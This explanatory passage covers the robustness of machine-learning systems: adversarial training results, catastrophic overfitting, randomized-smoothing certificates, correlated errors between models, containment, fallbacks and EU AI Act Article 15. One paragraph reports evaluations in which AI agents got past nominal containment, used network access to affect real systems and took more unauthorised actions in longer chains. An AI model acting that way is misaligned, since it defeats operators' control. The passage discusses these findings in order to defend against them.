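PGD only approximates the input change that maximizes a model's loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted it about 100,000 times from random points and found many different changes that produced very similar losses. This suggests that much worse changes are rare or hard to find, but it doesn't rule them out. Their model correctly classified 46 percent of attacked images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories.

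Scores have since risen a lot. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles results for 186 attack-resistant models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every model with the same four attacks. The table gives the most robust model in each test. The last column compares all the models in that test, on average, with ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

| Images and allowed change | Best model, ordinary accuracy | Best model, accuracy under attack | Average loss of ordinary accuracy |
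|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 brightness steps per value | 93.6% | 75.28% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, total length of 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8 brightness steps per value | 75.13% | 44.78% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4 brightness steps per value | 78.80% | 62.12% | 8.5 points |

About half of the comparisons behind the last column are approximate, because nobody had published an ordinary score for exactly the same design. When Bunzel used only exact matches, the loss on CIFAR-100 was smaller, at 14.0 points, and the losses in the other tests changed little.

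The most robust model on CIFAR-10 makes about 13 times as many mistakes on unaltered photographs as the best ordinary model, which is right 99.5 percent of the time. If an ordinary model gets every attacked image wrong, the robust model makes fewer mistakes overall only when attackers send more than about 7 percent of the images. If a mistake on an attacked image also does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the robust model is the better choice once attackers send more than about 0.08 percent of the images.

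The newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports a higher score on CIFAR-10, with 76.4 percent accuracy under attack and 91.9 percent on ordinary images. It replaced the last stage of an existing robust model that had scored 74.1 and 93.7 percent in the same tests, so accuracy under attack rose by 2.3 points and ordinary accuracy fell by 1.8. The new stage includes an abrupt step that hides the gradient from standard attacks, so the paper tested it with attacks through substitute models and a search that needs no gradient. This makes the score hard to compare with the leaderboard, and an attacker might still find a better method.

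More computing power alone probably won't make image classifiers as robust as people. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained models of different sizes on up to 100 million generated images. Extrapolating from the results, they predicted that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90 percent. They estimated that matching human performance with the methods of the time would take about 10^30 operations, nearly a billion times as many as they used for their best model.

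People would also score only about 90 percent on the benchmark's attacked images, according to a small test by Bartoldson and colleagues. Roughly a tenth of the images no longer looked like their original category after the attack. Those images are not adversarial examples by the usual definition, so the benchmark somewhat overstates how far models fall short.

### When the defence itself fails suddenly

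Running a ten-step attack at every training step multiplies the computation per step by about nine, according to Bartoldson and colleagues. Developers can avoid most of that computation by using a one-step attack, but the model sometimes learns to resist only that attack and abruptly loses its resistance to stronger ones. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting.

*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a network trained with the one-step method classified 61.6 percent of attacked images correctly when each value could change by up to 4 brightness levels. When the researchers raised the limit to 8 levels in both training and testing, it got none right, although its accuracy on unaltered images was still 84.9 percent. A developer who checked only accuracy on unaltered images would have missed the failure.

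Newer methods still have this problem. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a strong fast method that collapsed in half of its runs. With an added safeguard, none of four runs collapsed, and accuracy under attack averaged 50.45 percent. The safeguard probably helps, because if half of all runs still collapsed, four runs in a row would avoid collapse only 6 percent of the time.

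A model can also resist the kinds of changes it was trained on but fail on others. In *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026) tested leading CIFAR-10 models with several types of attack and found a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness. Talluri also cites a 2023 benchmark with nine attacks at 20 strengths each, in which the models did worse than random guessing when the attacker could pick the most damaging option.

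The experiment by Reznik and colleagues, which compared robust classifiers with people, points to the same limit. The classifiers had been trained to resist changes of up to 4 brightness steps to natural photographs, which does not directly constrain their answers on images that differ more. On generated images that all ten viewers labelled the same way, the classifiers targeted by those images agreed with people only 45.3 to 54.5 percent of the time. Among 17 other robust models, those with higher accuracy under attack did not agree with people noticeably more. Adversarial training therefore gives no assurance that a classifier will handle the factory's odd reflection, which would change many pixels by far more than a few brightness steps.

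### Proving that small changes cannot matter

A failed attack doesn't prove that no attack would succeed. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves a guarantee for a method that works with any classifier. The method makes many copies of a photograph, adds fresh random noise with standard deviation σ to each, and outputs the label the classifier gives most often.

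Let p_A be the chance that a noisy copy gets the most common label, A, and p_B the chance that it gets the runner-up, B. No change to the photograph with a straight-line length below R can alter the output, where

R = (σ / 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

If an attacker moves the photograph by a distance d, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, so copies become rarer behind the original photograph and more common in front. Since nobody knows the exact shape of the classifier's boundary, the proof assumes the worst case for label A, in which every point with that label lies behind a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change.

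Only the noise along that direction then matters. The boundary starts Φ⁻¹(p_A) standard deviations in front of the photograph, and the attacker's move brings it d/σ closer. The chance of label A is therefore still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ)

The same reasoning for label B, with the arrangement that helps it most, shows that its chance is at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d/σ)

Because Φ always increases, A stays ahead as long as

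Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ > Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d/σ

Solving for d gives the formula for R. Cohen and colleagues also proved that these two probabilities alone can't support a larger radius.

If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.99 and p_B is 0.01, the two inverse normal values are 2.326 and −2.326. The radius is then

R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) = 1.16

The earlier formula for random noise, which assumes a flat boundary, also gives 1.16 when σ is 0.5 and the model gets 1 percent of noisy copies wrong. The smoothing guarantee holds for a boundary of any shape because the output is a vote over many noisy copies.

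The operator has to estimate p_A by sampling. By the rule of three, if 300 noisy copies all get label A, the operator can be 95 percent confident that p_A is at least 0.99, which supports the radius of 1.16. Raising the radius to 2.0 at the same noise level would take about 100,000 copies, all labeled A. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet photographs with up to 100,000 copies each takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. At nearly two minutes per photograph, this is far too slow for a moving car. *RRISE* proposes training a second network to predict the result of the vote.

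In 2019, Cohen and colleagues could certify a correct answer for 49 percent of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5, 37 percent at 1.0 and 12 percent at 3.0. The noise also lowers ordinary accuracy, which was only 44 percent for the classifier they used at the largest radius.

### What the guarantee leaves out

A radius of 1.16 covers less than it may seem to. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a change of length 1.0 could alter one pixel by 255 brightness steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. But a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a change of length 1.16 spread evenly over all of them would alter each by less than one step. An attack that changes every value by 4 steps has a length of about 6.1, well outside the guarantee. A rotated part, a shadow or a reflection would usually change the image even more.

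The guarantee also covers only an answer's stability, not its correctness. If the factory's program labels 99 percent of noisy copies of the cracked part "sound", smoothing will certify that wrong answer with a radius of 1.16.

Software that checks guarantees can also have faults. Talluri cites a test that revealed bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks. Users should therefore test the checking software on cases with known answers.

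### Why a second model helps less than a second pump

A factory that needs reliable cooling can install a second pump, which may fail independently of the first, like the pair of sensors described earlier. Two different models that check the same photographs are much less likely to fail independently, because the photographs that confuse one often confuse the other. If each model fails with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, then

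chance that both fail = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If each model fails on 1 percent of photographs and the correlation between their failures is 0.1, both fail on about 11 of every 10,000 photographs. At a correlation of 0.7, both fail on about 70, so adding the second model prevents only 30 percent of the failures, compared with 99 percent for a second pump that fails independently.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. An operator who compares two models and investigates only their disagreements would therefore miss many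 of the cases where both are wrong.

More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models, but such close agreement suggests a common origin. A customer who buys from two suppliers may therefore not get two independent models.

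More recent studies of forecasting also found strong correlations. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents running on the same model. For N equally correlated agents, the number of independent agents that would be worth as much is

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Ten agents with a correlation of 0.68 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents. A market of ten such agents was right 67.6 percent of the time, no better than one agent working alone, which was right 70.2 percent of the time.

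*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found correlations between their errors of 0.74 to 0.82. These correlations probably overstate how many faults the models share, because some events are impossible to predict. If two forecasters both give an event a 70 percent chance and it doesn't happen, they have identical errors even if neither made a mistake.

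*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) raises the related objection that shared errors can come from difficult questions. For example, suppose half the questions are hard, and two models each get 39 percent of the hard questions and 1 percent of the easy ones wrong. Each model's overall error rate is 20 percent. Even if their errors on any given question are independent, both are wrong on 7.6 percent of questions, nearly twice the 4 percent calculated from the overall rate.

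If a cracked part gets past both of the factory's models, the right remedy depends on why they missed it. If both learned the same misleading pattern, a model trained on different data might help. If the crack is barely visible in the photograph, a third model would probably miss it too, and the factory would do better to add an ultrasonic test.

### Do attacks on one model work on another?

The same input may fool two models, but attacks generally work best on the model they target. Mądry and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 model classified 64 percent of images correctly when the attacks were designed against other models, compared with 46 percent under direct attack. The adversary trained to beat KataGo likewise won few games against other Go programs.

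The best recent evidence is indirect. Reznik and colleagues targeted four robust classifiers. Each agreed with people about half the time on images that targeted it, and 64.6 to 72.0 percent of the time on images that targeted other classifiers. Much of the mismatch with people seems specific to each model, though some is shared.

A second model may stop an attacker who knows about only the first, but an attacker who knows about both can look for an input that fools them together, as Carlini and Wagner did with classifiers and detectors.

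### Limiting what a failure can do

Containment limits the harm from a failure without requiring anyone to know what will trigger it. In the payments example, an attacker with a trigger could cause 500 wrong payments of €4,000 each in a month, losing the company €2 million. If the bank lets the program send no more than €20,000 a day to new accounts without a person's approval, a trigger that redirects money to such accounts can cost the company at most €20,000 in the first day, during which staff may notice the problem. The limit will also make some genuine new suppliers wait for payment.

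Such a limit has to operate outside the model. Pan and colleagues recommend describing an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's while restricting its authority like an untrusted account's. They mention security evaluations with ordinary safeguards reduced or disabled, in which agents got past nominal containment or used network access to affect real systems. They also cite experiments in which unauthorised actions became more common as agents passed work down longer chains, even when the agents completed more of their tasks. This is a reason to give each agent in a chain only the permissions it needs for its own part.

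Pan and colleagues give no figures for how much these measures reduce harm. The case for limited permissions is mostly logical, since an agent without permission to delete a database can't delete one unless the permission system also fails.

Making actions reversible reduces the harm from failures that get through. If the company holds each payment for a day and staff find 90 percent of wrong payments in that time, completed wrong payments fall from one every two months to one every 20 months. A backup limits the loss from a deleted database to the work done since the last copy, as long as the agent can't delete the backup too.

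An operator can also restrict the conditions in which a system runs, often within a day, as Waymo did when it kept its cars away from roads likely to flood. But passengers lose those trips, and the operator has to know which conditions to exclude.

Handing difficult cases to a person helps only when the system identifies them as difficult. The factory's program was too confident about the cracked part to refer it to a person. Reviewers also make mistakes, as a remote worker did in one of Waymo's school-bus incidents.

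### Fallbacks and the hazards they create

For a vehicle or a machine, engineers can add a simple controller that takes over when something goes wrong. A controller that only brakes is much easier to test than a model that drives through a city. But it has to take over early enough. If a car travels at speed v, the system takes time t to switch, and the brakes slow the car at rate a, then

distance needed = v × t + v² / (2a)

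If a car takes half a second to switch to its fallback and then slows by 7 metres per second every second, it needs about 32 metres to stop from 40 mph and 86 metres from 70 mph. Keeping the car on slower roads therefore also makes the fallback more effective.

Stopping is not always a safe fallback. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet. During a power cut there in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at intersections where the traffic lights were out and blocked other vehicles. A fallback that many cars share can cause trouble in many places at once.

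Frequent false alarms can make a fallback do more harm than good. The check described earlier raised about 1,000 false alarms for each trigger it caught. Suppose one unnecessary stop in 1,000 causes a collision, and a trigger causes a collision half the time if there is no fallback. Stopping for every alarm would then cause about two collisions for each one it prevented. The car could instead slow down at the first alarm and stop only if a second check also raises one, but this would leave less time to brake.

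### Fixing triggers one at a time

Developers often fix each trigger after it has caused a failure. How much this helps depends on whether a few common triggers cause most failures or a great many rare ones do. Let pᵢ be the chance that a request contains trigger i, and assume that every trigger causes a failure. If the developer fixes every trigger that appears in n requests, the expected failure rate afterwards is about

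the sum, over all triggers, of pᵢ × e^(−n × pᵢ)

The factor e^(−n × pᵢ) is the chance that trigger i has not yet appeared. The table shows how two systems that look equally reliable at launch compare after a million requests.

| | Ten common triggers | 10,000 rare triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of each trigger per request | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Failure rate at launch | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
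| Triggers fixed | 10 | About 100 |
| Expected failure rate afterwards | About 1 in 220 million | About 1 in 10,100 |

In the system with rare triggers, the developer does ten times as much work but removes only 1 percent of the failures. Before fixing anything, the developer can tell the two systems apart by checking whether failures repeat. Among 100 failures, each common trigger would appear about ten times, while almost every failure in the system with rare triggers would have a new trigger.

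A fix helps much more if it also covers similar cases. If the 10,000 rare triggers form 100 families of 100, and each fix removes a whole family, the same million requests would lead to about 63 fixes and cut the failure rate by 63 percent. Repeated attempts to defend KataGo show how hard it can be to find such a general fix. Developers can test how broadly a fix works by trying it on variations of the trigger that they held back while making it.

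Fixes can also introduce faults, as Waymo's change to its prediction software did. In the system with rare triggers, each fix lowers the failure rate by one in 100 million. If one fix in 100 adds a new trigger that appears once in a million requests, then on average the new failures cancel the gain.

If the developer removed 99 percent of the 10,000 triggers, 100 would remain, and an attacker would need only one. An attacker searching at random would need about 100 times as many attempts, but someone who already knew a remaining trigger would not be slowed down at all.

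### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires AI systems classed as high-risk to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must also declare the systems' accuracy levels, and the metrics used to measure them, in the instructions.

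The article covers accidental and deliberate causes of failure separately. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Technical redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans, may help achieve this. Paragraph 5, reproduced by activeMind.legal, covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit a system's weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including adversarial examples and manipulated training data.

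These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. This group includes AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, the duties apply from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

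*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. Article 15 is difficult to apply in practice because it sets no numerical threshold. It doesn't specify whether 75 percent accuracy under attack is "appropriate", or which attacks a provider should test. It requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement, which could make the duty more precise. Those benchmarks would also need to measure how often a backup fails together with the main system, because a second model added as technical redundancy could prevent very few failures if both models fail on the same inputs.
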